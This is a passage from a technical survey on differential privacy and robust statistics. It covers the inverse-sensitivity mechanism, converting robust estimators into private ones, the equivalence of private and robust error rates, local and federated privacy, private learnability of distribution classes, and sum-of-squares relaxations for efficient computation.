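Hopkins et al. and Asi et al. independently found the conversion, in papers that appeared within a few months of each other in 2022 and 2023. The method is black-box, meaning it uses only the estimator's robustness. The private trimmed means and M-estimators of earlier sections each relied on the structure of one kind of estimator. Propose-test-release and smooth sensitivity are more general, but their error has an extra factor of 1/ε that the conversion avoids.

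### A score that counts records

Let A be a deterministic robust estimator, S the dataset and t a candidate output. The score of t is the smallest number of records that must change to bring the estimate within a small distance ρ of t:

len_ρ(S; t) = min { d(S, S′) : ‖A(S′) − t‖ ≤ ρ },

where d(S, S′) is the number of records in which the two datasets differ. The inverse-sensitivity mechanism is the exponential mechanism with this score. It draws t with density proportional to exp(−ε · len_ρ(S; t)/2).

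Changing one record changes the score by at most 1. If k changes turn S into a dataset whose estimate is within ρ of t, then at most k + 1 changes turn any neighbour of S into that same dataset, because one change turns the neighbour back into S. This holds for every dataset, every candidate and every estimator, so the mechanism is ε-differentially private even if A is a bad estimator.

A bad estimator makes the output useless, though. The table compares the median and the average on 10,000 standard normal draws, with ε = 1, ρ close to 0, and outputs restricted to the range from −10 to 10.

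| Distance of candidate from the estimate | Median: score | Median: weight | Average: score | Average: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 2 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.0025 | 10 | 0.007 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.025 | 100 | 10^-22 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 3,400 | 10^-741 | 1 | 0.61 |

One changed record can move the average anywhere, so the mechanism's output is close to uniform over the whole range. With the median, the weight falls so quickly away from the sample median that the output is almost always very close to it.

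The distance ρ matters when the estimator cannot produce every value. For example, an estimator that rounds to two decimal places never returns 0.123, so without ρ almost every candidate would have an infinite score.

The score predates the conversion: Johnson and Shmatikov used it in 2013 to explore genomic data privately. Asi and Duchi studied its accuracy in detail in *Near Instance-Optimality in Differential Privacy* (2020). They call the basic mechanism "perhaps folklore" and report that McSherry and Talwar considered it while developing the exponential mechanism but left it out of their paper. The new result in 2022 was that robustness is enough to make the mechanism accurate.

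The score needs a deterministic estimator, because a randomised one has no single output on S′. Asi and colleagues remove the randomness by returning the centre of the ball of radius α that contains the most output probability. If the randomised estimator is within α of the truth more than half the time, the ball of radius α around the truth contains more than half the probability, and so does the chosen ball. The two balls therefore overlap, so their centres are at most 2α apart. The error and the failure probability both at most double.

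### Why robustness makes the output accurate

Suppose that A always returns a point within distance R of the origin, and that it is (η, β, α)-robust with

η ≥ 2(d ln(R/α + 1) + ln(1/β))/(nε).

Asi and colleagues prove that the mechanism with ρ = α then has an error of at most 4α with probability at least 1 − 2β.

With probability at least 1 − β, the sample S is good, meaning that A stays within α of the true parameter μ after any ηn changes to S. On a good sample, the argument has four steps:

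1. If t has a score of at most ηn, then some dataset S′ within ηn changes of S has an estimate within α of t. Robustness puts that same estimate within α of μ, so t is within 2α of μ.
2. Every candidate within α of A(S) has score 0 and weight 1. The total weight of all candidates is therefore at least V, the volume of a ball of radius α.
3. A candidate with a score above ηn has a weight of at most e^(−εηn/2). All candidates lie within R + α of the origin, and a ball of that radius has volume (R/α + 1)^d · V.
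4. The mechanism therefore picks a candidate with a score above ηn with probability at most e^(−εηn/2) · (R/α + 1)^d. The condition on η makes this at most β.

This argument gives an error of 2α. Asi and colleagues get 4α because they compare the output with A(S) and then A(S) with μ.

The term d ln(R/α) in the condition on η corresponds to the logarithm of the number of candidates in the case of a finite list. Brown explains this by the volume of the ball, which grows like R^d.

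The number of corrupted records that A must tolerate grows with the dimension. With R/α = 1,000, ε = 1 and β = 5 percent, it is about 20 in one dimension and 13,800 in 1,000 dimensions. A dataset of 10,000 records has fewer records than that, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it in 1,000 dimensions.

The private output also remains robust. If an adversary has corrupted m records, a candidate that scores K on the corrupted data scores at most K + m on the clean sample. The same proof then works for any estimator that tolerates K + m bad records.

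### The median, with noise of 0.0005

For the median, the score of t is about the number of records between t and the sample median, so this is nearly the same mechanism as the private median in the first section. On the normal sample, the score is about 0.399 · n · |t − median|, and the mechanism adds approximately Laplace noise of scale

2/(ε · n · 0.399),

which is 0.0005 at ε = 1, a twenty-fifth of the median's sampling error.

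With R = 10, ρ = 0.001 and ε = 1, the general proof gives about the same accuracy as the earlier direct calculation, with 95 percent of outputs within 0.007 of the sample median. The sample median is within 0.025 of the truth with 95 percent probability, so the private estimate is within about 0.032 of the truth with at least 90 percent probability. If an adversary corrupts another 100 records, this error bound rises to about 0.057.

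Noise scaled to smooth sensitivity was ten times larger in the same example, and the difference can be much greater. Suppose the sample has a gap of length 5 that begins 40 records above the median. At ε = 1 and δ = 10^-6, smooth sensitivity multiplies the gap's length by about 0.24, so the Laplace noise has a scale of more than 2. The inverse-sensitivity mechanism gives candidates inside the gap a score of about 40 and a weight of e^-20. Its output falls in the gap about once in 100,000 runs, and the noise is otherwise as small as before.

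Asi and Duchi prove that this advantage holds on every dataset for a large class of functions, including all continuous real-valued functions on convex domains. They point out that PTR adds a lot of noise, or fails, if even one nearby dataset has high local sensitivity. Smooth sensitivity can also add more noise than necessary. They show that on some datasets even noise scaled to the local sensitivity, which would not be private, is too large.

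They also give a lower bound for each dataset. Let ω(S; k) be the furthest that k changes to S can move the estimate. A mechanism is unbiased, in the sense they use for absolute error, if the true value is a median of its output. For every k ≥ 1, an unbiased ε-DP mechanism has an expected absolute error on S of at least

ω(S; k)/(2(e^(2kε) + 1)).

With k = 1/(2ε), this bound is about ω(S; k)/7.4. A private answer must therefore be off by roughly as much as on the order of 1/ε changes to the data can move the estimate. The mechanism's error has the same form, except that its number of changes includes logarithmic factors.

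The comparison is sharper for functions with finitely many values. Call a mechanism unbiased if no wrong value is more likely than the correct one. An unbiased ε-DP mechanism returns the correct value with probability at most 1/Σ e^(−2ε·len(S; t)), where the sum runs over all possible values t. The inverse-sensitivity mechanism with parameter 4ε returns it with exactly this probability, so it is at least as accurate on every dataset as any unbiased ε-DP mechanism, but its privacy parameter is four times as large.

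### Using the error at every corruption level

The proof above assumes that every candidate with a score above ηn could lie anywhere in the allowed region. This is too pessimistic for a good robust estimator, because an adversary who changes slightly more than ηn records can usually move the estimate only slightly further. Hopkins and colleagues instead use a function α(η) that bounds the estimator's error at every corruption level η from 0 to 1.

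The analyst picks a level η₀ and runs the mechanism with ρ = α(η₀). The error is then at most 2α(η₀), with probability at least 1 − 2β, if n is at least a constant times

max over η between η₀ and 1 of [d ln(2α(η)/α(η₀)) + ln(1/β) + ln(ηn)]/(ηε).

The ln(ηn) term is negligible unless n is exponentially large in d.

The proof sorts the candidates by score. A candidate with score ηn is within α(η₀) of some estimate whose own error is at most α(η), so it lies within 2α(η) of the truth. All such candidates fill at most (2α(η)/α(η₀))^d times the volume of the ball with score 0, and their weight falls exponentially in ηn. Each corruption level η therefore gives a lower bound on n, and n must meet the largest of these bounds.

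The bound can still be too high when the possible estimates fill only a small part of a ball of radius 2α(η). Hopkins and colleagues give the example of estimating the mean of a normal distribution when error is measured by the largest error in any one coordinate.

### A normal mean in d dimensions

For d-dimensional normal data with identity covariance and a mean of length at most R, the best robust estimators have an error of order α + η if they have at least about d/α² records and η is below 1/2. When η is 1/2 or more, the only guarantee is that the estimate stays in the allowed region, so α(η) is about R. Hopkins and colleagues set η₀ = α and check the requirement at each level:

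- For η close to α, the ratio α(η)/α(η₀) is a constant. The requirement is n ≥ (d + ln(1/β))/(αε), up to constants.
- As η rises towards 1/2, the ratio grows like η/α, but only its logarithm appears in the numerator, while the denominator grows in proportion to η. The requirement is never more than a constant times the previous one.
- From η = 1/2 onwards, the ratio is about R/α, and the requirement is n ≥ d ln(R/α)/ε. The part that comes from ln(1/α) is smaller than d/(αε), which leaves d ln R/ε.

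Adding the records that the robust estimator itself needs gives, for constant β,

n ≥ d/α² + d/(αε) + (d ln R)/ε,

which is optimal up to constants.

With d = 100, α = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and R = 1,000, the three terms are 10,000, 10,000 and about 6,900, ignoring constants. The simpler theorem of Asi and colleagues multiplies ln(R/α) by d/(αε) instead of d/ε, so its privacy term is about 92,000. Both papers use essentially the same mechanism, so the difference comes from the analysis.

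These formulas describe how the sample size scales, but the proven constants are large. Asi and colleagues convert the Tukey median, using a robustness guarantee that holds when up to 5 percent of records are corrupted. They bound the private estimate's error by C times the sum of √(d/n) and a privacy term, and their proof gives a C of at least 168. With d = 100, the bound is below 1 only if n exceeds 2.8 million.

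The same method works for other problems. Asi and colleagues let the error be any loss that satisfies the triangle inequality and is at most a constant times the distance used in the score. The loss can depend on unknown quantities, such as the covariance in Mahalanobis distance, because the mechanism never computes the loss.

For estimators whose output has at most s nonzero coordinates, the mechanism considers only candidates with that property. The factor d ln(R/α + 1) then becomes s(ln(ed/s) + ln(R/α + 1)). With d = 1,000, s = 20, R/α = 1,000 and ε = 1, this lowers the number of corrupted records the estimator must tolerate from about 13,800 to about 470, ignoring the small β term.

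According to Asi and colleagues, the conversion gave the first pure-DP algorithms with near-optimal error for linear regression and principal component analysis on normally distributed data. Principal component analysis estimates the direction of greatest variance. An earlier pure-DP method for this task had a privacy error of about d²/(nε), and the conversion reduces it to about d/(nε), up to logarithmic factors.

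### Why pure privacy needs a bounded parameter

The mechanism fails if the parameter can be any real number. Changing about half the records can move the median to any value, so in the normal example at ε = 1 every candidate has a weight of at least about e^-2500. The total weight over the real line is therefore infinite, so no probability distribution has the required density.

No other pure-DP mechanism avoids the problem, by a packing argument that Hopkins and colleagues credit to Hardt and Talwar. A ball of radius R contains at least (R/(2α))^d points that are more than 2α apart, and the balls of radius α around these points do not overlap. Suppose an ε-DP algorithm estimates the mean to within α, with probability at least 1 − β, whichever of the points is the true mean. Any dataset can become any other through n changes, so by group privacy the algorithm's output on one fixed dataset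 falls in each of these balls with probability at least (1 − β)e^(−nε). The probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so

nε ≥ d ln(R/(2α)) + ln(1 − β).

As R goes to infinity, so does the number of records required.

This is hardly a restriction in one dimension, as Chaudhuri and Hsu's similar bound showed, but in high dimensions it can prevent the analyst from learning much. For example, with d = 1,000, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, R can be at most about 5.4α, so the analyst must already know the mean almost as precisely as the algorithm will estimate it.

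### Approximate privacy without a known range

Approximate differential privacy allows the mechanism to give distant candidates no weight. Asi and colleagues set the score to infinity whenever it exceeds a threshold K. Every output is then within ρ of an estimate that K changes to the data can produce, however large the parameter space is.

Truncation creates a privacy risk at the cutoff. A candidate with score K on one dataset can have score K + 1 on a neighbour, where the mechanism never outputs it. An observer who sees that output can rule out the neighbour, so the total probability of such candidates must be about δ or less. Each has a weight of only e^(−εK/2), but on some datasets they might fill such a large volume that their total probability is still too high.

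Suppose, however, that K + 1 changes to the dataset move the estimate by at most B. Then on this dataset and its neighbours, K changes move the estimate by at most 2B. With ρ = 2B, the edge candidates lie in a ball of radius 4B, and the candidates with score 0 fill a ball of radius 2B. The ratio of the balls' volumes is 2^d, so the edge candidates have total probability at most 2^d · e^(−εK/2). A threshold K of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε makes this small enough.

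Robustness ensures that B is small on typical samples but not on every dataset, so the algorithm first runs a private safety test, as in PTR:

1. Call a dataset unsafe if K + 1 changes to it can move the estimate by more than B.
2. Count how many records must change to make S unsafe, and add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to the count.
3. If the noisy count exceeds (2/ε) ln(1/min(δ, β)), draw an output using the truncated score, with privacy parameter ε/2.
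4. Otherwise, halt without an answer.

A typical sample S passes. Suppose A stays within α of μ after any ηn changes to S, and let K + 1 = ηn/2 and B = 2α. If a dataset is within ηn/2 changes of S, changing up to ηn/2 more records keeps it within ηn changes of S. The estimates before and after these further changes are then both within α of μ, so they are within 2α of each other. The nearest unsafe dataset is therefore more than ηn/2 changes away from S.

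The theorem requires A to tolerate a corrupted fraction of

η ≥ 8(d + ln(1/min(δ, β)))/(nε),

and it bounds the error by 7α with probability at least 1 − 2β. R does not appear, although the analyst must still supply B, which requires some knowledge of the scale of the data.

The constants add substantial error in small problems. For the median of 10,000 normal draws at ε = 1 and δ = 10^-6, the condition covers about 119 corrupted records, which gives an α of about 0.054 and ρ = 4α, or 0.22. All candidates within ρ of the median have score 0, so the mechanism's output is spread almost evenly over that range, and ρ is about seventeen times the sampling error. PTR by direct count has noise of scale 0.025 in the same setting. The mechanism's better dependence on ε shows at ε = 0.1, where ρ is about 1.3 and the PTR noise has scale 2.5.

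Hopkins and colleagues replace the search for unsafe datasets with a stronger condition on the estimator, which they call worst-case robustness. The estimator may return "reject" instead of an estimate. If it gives estimates on two datasets that differ in less than a fraction η* of their records, those estimates must be within α(η*) of each other. This must hold for all datasets, not just typical samples. On samples from the intended distribution, the estimator must also remain accurate at every corruption level below η*.

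The plain median violates the condition on the neighbouring datasets with 5,000 and 5,001 zeros. An analyst who knows that the data have variance 1 can fix this by rejecting any dataset in which fewer than 80 percent of the records lie within 3 of the median. If two datasets pass this check and differ in at most 15 percent of their records, at least 45 percent of the records are common to both and within 3 of both medians, so the medians are at most 6 apart. A normal sample still passes after an adversary changes 15 percent of it, while the dataset with 5,000 zeros and 5,000 Λs fails.

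The private mechanism computes T, the lowest score of any candidate. T is 0 whenever the estimator accepts the dataset. If T is below 0.1η*n, the mechanism samples a candidate, and if T is above 0.2η*n, it rejects. Between these thresholds, the probability of rejection rises with T gradually enough to satisfy (ε,δ)-differential privacy. When the mechanism samples, it considers only candidates with scores below 0.3η*n.

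For the modified median with η* = 0.15, these three thresholds are 150, 300 and 450 records. The dataset with 5,000 zeros and 5,000 Λs is about 3,000 changes away from the nearest dataset that the estimator accepts, so the mechanism always rejects it.

Worst-case robustness also limits the volume of the edge candidates. On any dataset where the mechanism goes ahead, every candidate with a score below 0.4η*n lies in a single ball of radius 2α(η*), which replaces the region of radius R. The required n is then the earlier maximum, taken only over η between η₀ and η*, plus a term of order ln(1/δ)/(η*ε).

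For the d-dimensional normal mean, η* is a constant and α(η*) is bounded, so the number of records needed is

n ≥ d/α² + d/(αε) + ln(1/δ)/ε.

In the example with d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the last term is about 140 at δ = 10^-6, compared with 6,900 for the term in R under pure privacy.

Hopkins and colleagues say that simple adaptations of standard robust estimators for means, covariances and regression have the worst-case property. Asi and colleagues' version works with any robust estimator, but its safety test requires searching for the nearest unsafe dataset. In both versions, computing even one score generally requires searching over datasets, so a fast robust estimator does not automatically give a fast private one.

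## When are the best private and robust error rates the same?

For a one-dimensional statistic with a bounded range, the best ε-DP error matches, up to constants, the best error when a fraction of order ln(n)/(nε) of the records is corrupted. Asi and colleagues proved this by combining the conversions from private to robust algorithms and back. The match weakens in high dimensions and fails when people randomise their own records.

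### The equivalence in one dimension

Fix a family of distributions and a statistic such as the mean. Let α_priv(ε, β) be the smallest error that an ε-DP algorithm can guarantee with probability at least 1 − β for every distribution in the family. Let α_rob(η, β) be the smallest error that any algorithm can guarantee, with the same probability, after an adversary corrupts a fraction η of the sample.

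The robust-to-private conversion at most quadruples the error of a deterministic robust estimator and doubles its failure probability. In the other direction, group privacy multiplies a private algorithm's failure probability by at most e^(nεη) when ηn records change. Together they give

α_priv(ε, 2β) ≤ 4α_rob(η, β) ≤ 4α_priv(ε, e^(−nεη)β).

If η = C ln(n)/(nε) for a large enough constant C, then e^(−nεη) is n^(−C), so the private failure probabilities at the two ends differ only by a polynomial factor. If α_priv changes continuously with the failure probability, the private error matches the robust error to within a factor of 4 at some failure probability between these ends.

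Asi and colleagues instead fix the private failure probability and look for a matching robust one, assuming that α_rob is continuous. The range in their printed proof extends above 1, but a failure probability can't exceed 1. Fixing the robust failure probability first, as above, avoids this problem.

Suppose we have 10,000 draws from a normal distribution whose mean lies between −1 and 1, with ε = 1 and β = 1 percent. The conversion requires an estimator that tolerates 19 corrupted records. The best private error at a failure probability of 2 percent is at most four times the best robust error against 19 corrupted records. That robust error is no larger than the best private error at a failure probability of about 6 · 10^-11.

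The equivalence has four main conditions:

- The statistic lies in a known, bounded range, which pure privacy requires anyway.
- ε is much larger than ln(n)/n, because otherwise η would not be small.
- Both failure probabilities are polynomially small in n, but they may differ. This rarely matters, because most error rates depend on β only through ln(1/β), and a polynomial change in β multiplies that logarithm by a constant.
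- The best error on clean data is at least n^(−c) for some constant c. The conversion requires robustness to a number of records that grows with the logarithm of the range divided by the error, so a tiny error would make that number too large.

A simple case shows why the last condition is needed. Suppose every record equals the unknown μ, which can be any number between −1 and 1. The most common value in the sample is μ even if an adversary has changed 49 percent of the records, so the best robust error is zero. But every ε-DP algorithm has an error of at least order e^(−nε), by the packing argument.

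For ordinary problems, the two rates agree as the theorem predicts. If a distribution has k finite moments, the corruption error is of order η^(1−1/k) and the privacy error is of order (1/(nε))^(1−1/k). These match when η = 1/(nε). For example, with k = 2, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, both are about 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Asi and colleagues also show that the robust-to-private conversion can produce a nearly optimal private algorithm. Their proof applies the conversion to the best private algorithm, which is robust by group privacy. This can't be used to find a good private algorithm, because it starts from the best one, but it shows that converting some robust estimator gives a private error within a factor of 8 of the best. The failure probability grows considerably. In the normal example, it rises from 10^-12 to about half a percent.

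### Constant factors in binary testing

As noted earlier, when testing between two known distributions, increasing η by even a small constant factor can greatly raise the number of records a robust test needs. Halving ε at most doubles the number a private test needs, up to constants, because the analyst can run the original test on a random half of a dataset twice as large. This difference looks inconsistent with an equivalence between privacy and robustness.

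Vallinayagam and colleagues resolve the apparent paradox by noting that the conversions relate η to nε instead of to ε alone. A private test on n records tolerates a corrupted fraction η of order 1/(nε), and a robust test on as many records yields a private one with ε of order 1/(nη). Let ε*(n) be the smallest ε for which a private test can work with n records. Up to constants, a robust test then needs the smallest n for which n · ε*(n) is at most 1/η.

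The earlier pair of distributions, in which only Q produces zeros and the frequencies of ones and twos differ slightly, makes this concrete. Ignoring constants, the numbers are:

| Records n | Smallest ε | n · ε | Corruption tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 percent |
| 5,000 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.1 percent |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 100 | 1 percent |

Near 10,000 records, the private test switches from counting zeros to comparing ones and twos, and the smallest possible ε drops from about 0.1 to about 0.01 with little extra data. Correspondingly, the number of records a robust test needs jumps from 1,000 for corruption below about 0.1 percent to 10,000 for corruption between about 0.1 and 1 percent.

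The conversions locate the value of η at which the jump occurs only to within a constant factor, because each conversion introduces its own constants. For η in that range, they do not determine whether a robust test needs 1,000 records or 10,000. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove directly that a very small relative change in η can cause a jump, which the conversions are too coarse to show.

### The factor of d

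In d dimensions, converting a private estimator into a robust one still protects against only about ln(n)/ε corrupted records, but converting a robust estimator into a private one requires the robust estimator to tolerate about d times as many. The best private error therefore lies between the best robust errors at corruption levels η and roughly dη. Because robust error often grows in proportion to η, Asi and colleagues describe the guarantee as weaker by a factor of about d.

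The best private and robust error rates differ when estimating a normal mean with Euclidean error. With n = 1,000,000 records, d = 100 and ε = 0.001, the corrupted fraction η = 1/(nε) is 0.1 percent. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best robust error is about √(d/n) + η = 0.011, and the best private error is about √(d/n) + d/(nε) = 0.11, ten times as large.

Requiring a very small failure probability β removes this gap. By group privacy, an ε-DP algorithm with β = e^(−d) tolerates on the order of d/ε corrupted records. When estimating the mean of a normal distribution, the required sample size depends on d + ln(1/β), so lowering β to e^(−d) changes it only by a constant factor.

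### Error in the largest coordinate

Sometimes the generic conversion gives the wrong dependence on d even when the robust estimator is optimal. Hopkins and colleagues show this for a d-dimensional normal mean of length at most R, when the error is the largest error in any one coordinate. Up to logarithmic factors, the generic bound on the number of records is

ln d/α² + d/(αε) + (d ln R)/ε.

A finer analysis, with a carefully chosen robust estimator, replaces d/(αε) with

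d^(2/3)/(αε^(2/3)) + √d/(αε).

With d = 10,000, α = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and R = 10, the total falls from about 10.3 million to about 640,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The generic bound is high because it assumes that an adversary can move every coordinate by about η at once, so that the possible estimates fill a cube. An adversary can do this to the coordinate-wise median by making the same ηn records enormous in every coordinate. Even so, the median's largest error in any coordinate is close to the best possible.

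But an adversary can disguise one normal distribution as another only if their means are within a Euclidean distance of about η. A shift of that length can move one coordinate by η, or every coordinate by only η/√d. A better estimator therefore keeps its possible values close to a Euclidean ball. In 100 dimensions, a ball fills about 10^-70 of the volume of the cube that encloses it.

To build such an estimator, Hopkins and colleagues look for a dataset that agrees with the given one in all but ηn records and has the tails of a typical normal sample in every direction. The estimate is the average of that dataset. On typical data, ignoring logarithms, corruption moves it by at most about η in any coordinate and about η + √(ηd/n) in Euclidean distance. The privacy analysis then has three steps:

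1. The mechanism gives a score of 0 to candidates that are within α of the estimate in every coordinate and within about α√d in Euclidean distance. These candidates fill at least half of a Euclidean ball of radius about α√d.
2. Candidates with score ηn lie in a ball whose radius is larger by about η + √(ηd/n). The logarithm of the ratio of the volumes is at most about √d · η/α + d√η/(α√n).
3. The weight of these candidates falls exponentially in εηn, so n must be at least that logarithm divided by εη. The part √d · η/α gives n ≥ √d/(αε). The other part is most demanding at η ≈ α, where it gives n^(3/2) ≥ d/(α^(3/2)ε), or n ≥ d^(2/3)/(αε^(2/3)).

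The term (d ln R)/ε remains because an adversary who changes at least half the records can move the estimate anywhere in the allowed region. The private rate therefore depends on the set of estimates that an adversary can produce, as well as on the largest robust error at each η.

### Small error and small change

A robust estimator stays close to the truth after corruption, but it may not stay equally close to its own value on the clean sample. Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026) study this second distance in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*. The empirical sensitivity of an estimator f on a dataset X is the largest distance between f(X) and f(Y) over all datasets Y that differ from X in at most ηn records. They average the square of this sensitivity over samples from the distribution and take the square root.

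For the median of 10,000 normal draws, the usual error is about 0.0125 both before and after one record changes. These errors alone imply only that the two estimates are within about 0.025 of each other, but the estimates typically differ by at most about 0.00025. The artificial estimator from the first section adds 0.01 to the median whenever the number of positive records is even. It has nearly the same robust error as the median, but one ordinary change can move it by 0.01.

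Low empirical sensitivity is the stronger property for an accurate estimator because, by the triangle inequality, an estimate that starts near the truth and moves little must end near the truth. It is also closer to what privacy requires, because the error of the inverse-sensitivity mechanism depends on how far a given number of changes to the data can move the estimate. It does not provide privacy by itself, since it is an average over typical samples and privacy must hold on every dataset.

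Iverson and colleagues prove that accuracy forces a minimum amount of movement. If an estimator of a d-dimensional normal mean has an expected squared error of order d/n for every mean, its empirical sensitivity for some mean is at least of order

η + √(ηd/n).

The term η arises because an accurate estimator must follow real changes in the mean. Samples from two normal distributions whose means differ by η can be paired so that fewer than ηn records differ, with high probability when ηn is not too small. An accurate estimator must give different answers on the two samples, so an adversary can move it by order η by changing those records. For very small η, the proof instead shifts a few random records by a small constant, which looks almost the same as shifting every record slightly.

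The term √(ηd/n) arises even without bad data. An accurate estimate must vary from sample to sample, with a variance of order d/n for some value of the true mean. Replacing an η fraction of the records with fresh draws from the same distribution accounts for about an η share of that variance, so the estimate typically moves by about √(ηd/n). With d = 100 and n = 10,000, replacing one record (η = 0.0001) moves the estimate by about 0.001, which is ten times η but a hundredth of the estimation error.

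The bound is tight up to logarithmic factors. The estimator that matches it uses a method adapted from *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* to stay close to the clean sample's average, but it is not computationally efficient. An efficient version has a sensitivity of about η + √(η√(d/n)), or 0.003 in the same example. Iverson and colleagues leave open whether an efficient estimator can achieve lower sensitivity.

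### Local privacy

Everything so far assumes that a trusted analyst holds the data. Under local differential privacy, each person randomises their own record before sending it, as in the coin-flip survey. Because of the extra noise, the best private error rate no longer matches the best robust error rate at a corrupted fraction of 1/(nε).

Suppose 10,000 people each hold a number between −1 and 1, and ε = 1. One corrupted record can move the average by at most 0.0002, and a trusted analyst can make the average private by adding Laplace noise of that same scale. If each person instead adds Laplace noise of scale 2 to their own number before sharing it, the noise in the average is √n = 100 times as large, with a standard deviation of about 0.028, and no local method can do much better.

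Li, Berrett and Yu (2022), in *On robustness and local differential privacy*, study local privacy when the original records are subject to Huber contamination. Their general lower bound separates the error due to contamination from the error due to privacy. They give procedures that are optimal under both constraints, and they partly answer when locally private procedures are robust and when robust procedures can be made private efficiently.

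An adversary who controls the messages can do more damage than one who controls only the records. Suppose each record is −1 or 1, the true mean is 0 and ε = 0.1. With randomised response, the analyst must multiply each noisy answer by about 20 to get an unbiased estimate. If the adversary changes 1 percent of the records to 1 but those people still randomise honestly, the estimate shifts by 0.01. If those people instead skip the randomisation and always send 1, it shifts by 0.2.

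*Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (Ng, Berrett and Yu, 2026) studies a setting between the trusted analyst and local privacy. Several servers each hold a batch of records and release only private summaries, and a contaminated server's whole batch may come from an arbitrary distribution. The setting reduces to the trusted analyst when there is only one server, and to local privacy when each server holds one record. If all servers have the same batch size and privacy parameter, privacy and contamination again contribute separately to the error.

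The errors due to privacy and contamination interact when the servers differ. For example, one group of servers may have weak privacy requirements but small batches, while another has large batches but strict requirements. The first group can be more useful when privacy is the only concern, and the second when contamination is. If neither group is useful under both constraints, the best achievable error can exceed both the error due to privacy alone and the error due to contamination alone. Ng and colleagues show that the most informative group of similar servers alone determines the best rate, up to logarithmic factors, so the optimal method sometimes uses only a tiny share of the data.

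### Which classes can be learned at all?

A more basic question than the rate is whether any finite number of records is enough to learn a whole distribution from a known class. A class is learnable if, for every target error α > 0, there is a finite sample size that lets the analyst find, with high probability, a distribution within total variation distance α of the true one, no matter which member of the class is the true one.

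Some classes of distributions are learnable but not learnable under pure privacy. The packing argument shows this for normal distributions with variance 1 and any real mean. In 2022, Hassan Ashtiani conjectured that every learnable class is learnable under (ε,δ)-differential privacy.

*Not All Learnable Distribution Classes are Privately Learnable* (Bun, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) refuted a version of the conjecture in which the target error α is fixed. Each distribution in the paper's class has d coins with hidden biases, where d can be any integer above 1. With probability α/2, a record shows one flip of each of the d coins. Otherwise it shows one flip of a single random coin. Without privacy, about 1/α³ records are enough for any d, because about 1/α² of them show every coin. A private algorithm cannot rely so heavily on these few records, and the number it needs grows at least as fast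 as √d, so no finite number is enough for the whole class.

This does not settle the conjecture under the usual definition, because the class is not learnable to every target error. To reach an error well below α/2, the analyst would have to learn the joint distribution of all d coins, which takes more records as d grows.

Afzali, Ashtiani and colleagues (2026), in *Actually, All Learnable Distribution Classes Are Privately Learnable*, proved the conjecture under the usual definition. Two of them found the initial proof, for countable domains, independently by prompting GPT-5.6 Sol, and the group verified and extended it. The main algorithm works as follows:

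1. Split the data into about ln(1/δ)/ε parts and run the non-private learner on each, aiming for a much smaller error than the final target.
2. Draw a synthetic dataset from each learned distribution, using the same random numbers for all of them. Because the distributions are close, most of these datasets are exactly identical.
3. Privately release the most common synthetic dataset and run the non-private learner on it.

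The shared randomness in step 2 is like one sequence of random points scattered over a graph. The point selected for each distribution is the first one that falls under its density curve. If two distributions are at total variation distance t, their selected points differ with probability at most 2t.

The theorem guarantees that a finite sample is enough, but the bound can be much larger than the non-private sample size. If the non-private learner needs 1/α² records, the private bound grows like 1/α⁴, with a constant above 20 million, not counting the factors that depend on ε, δ and β.

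*Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (Ben-David et al., 2024) shows that every learnable class remains learnable when an adversary adds bad data. A class may stop being learnable when the adversary deletes data instead, for instance by removing rare records that reveal the rest of the distribution.

| If a class is learnable, is it also learnable... | Answer |
|---|---|
| under pure privacy? | not always |
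| under approximate privacy, at the same fixed error? | not always |
| under approximate privacy, if it is learnable to every error? | yes |
| with added bad data? | yes |
| with deleted data? | not always |

Together, these results imply that some classes are learnable under approximate privacy but not under general corruption. Group privacy does not rule this out, because the adversary here controls a constant fraction of the records. Afzali and colleagues also prove that every agnostically learnable class is agnostically learnable under approximate privacy. In agnostic learning, the true distribution may lie outside the class.

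## Can the conversion run in polynomial time in high dimensions?

The generic conversion takes exponential time, but researchers have found polynomial-time versions for means, covariances and linear regression. These versions need a robust estimator built with the sum-of-squares method. They use close to the smallest possible number of records, but their running times are still long, and the main papers report no experiments.

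### Two obstacles

The inverse-sensitivity mechanism scores a candidate by the number of records that must change before the robust estimator returns a value near it. Hopkins and colleagues give two reasons why the mechanism is slow even when the estimator is fast.

Computing one candidate's score appears to require a search over all altered datasets. For the median this search is easy, because the records can be sorted and the alteration that changes the fewest records always moves those nearest the middle. Records in many dimensions have no such order, and there are about 10^242 ways to choose which 100 of 10,000 records to replace.

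The mechanism must also draw a candidate with the right probability, which depends on the scores of all the others. In 100 dimensions, a grid with only ten values per coordinate has 10^100 candidates. Sampling algorithms usually avoid listing every candidate by taking a random walk through the space, but the walk can get stuck if the good candidates form several separate clusters. A stuck walk would damage privacy as well as accuracy, because the privacy guarantee covers only the intended output distribution.

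### Relaxing the score

Hopkins and colleagues start from robust estimators that look for an imaginary clean dataset close to the real one. Let X_i be the real records and X′_i the imaginary ones, and let w_i be 1 if record i is kept and 0 if it is replaced. The estimator looks for values that satisfy these conditions:

- w_i² = w_i, so each w_i is 0 or 1.
- Σw_i = n − t, so exactly t records are replaced.
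- w_i X_i = w_i X′_i, so the kept records do not change.
- The imaginary records look like a sample from the intended distribution. Further polynomial inequalities express this, for example by limiting the variance in every direction.

Solving such a system exactly is hard in general. The sum-of-squares method instead looks for a pseudoexpectation, a table that lists an "average" for each low-degree product of the unknowns, as if the unknowns were random. These numbers need to satisfy only some of the properties of real averages. The number 1 must average to 1, squares must not have negative averages, and the system's conditions must hold on average even after multiplication by other low-degree polynomials. A semidefinite program can search for such a table in polynomial time.

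The relaxed score of a candidate is the smallest t for which some pseudoexpectation passes the tests and puts the mean of the imaginary dataset within α of the candidate. Changing one real record changes this score by at most 1, so privacy follows as before.

Accuracy is less obvious. Every true solution yields a valid table, but a valid table can exist without a true solution. The relaxed score can therefore be lower than the original, which might make bad candidates look good.

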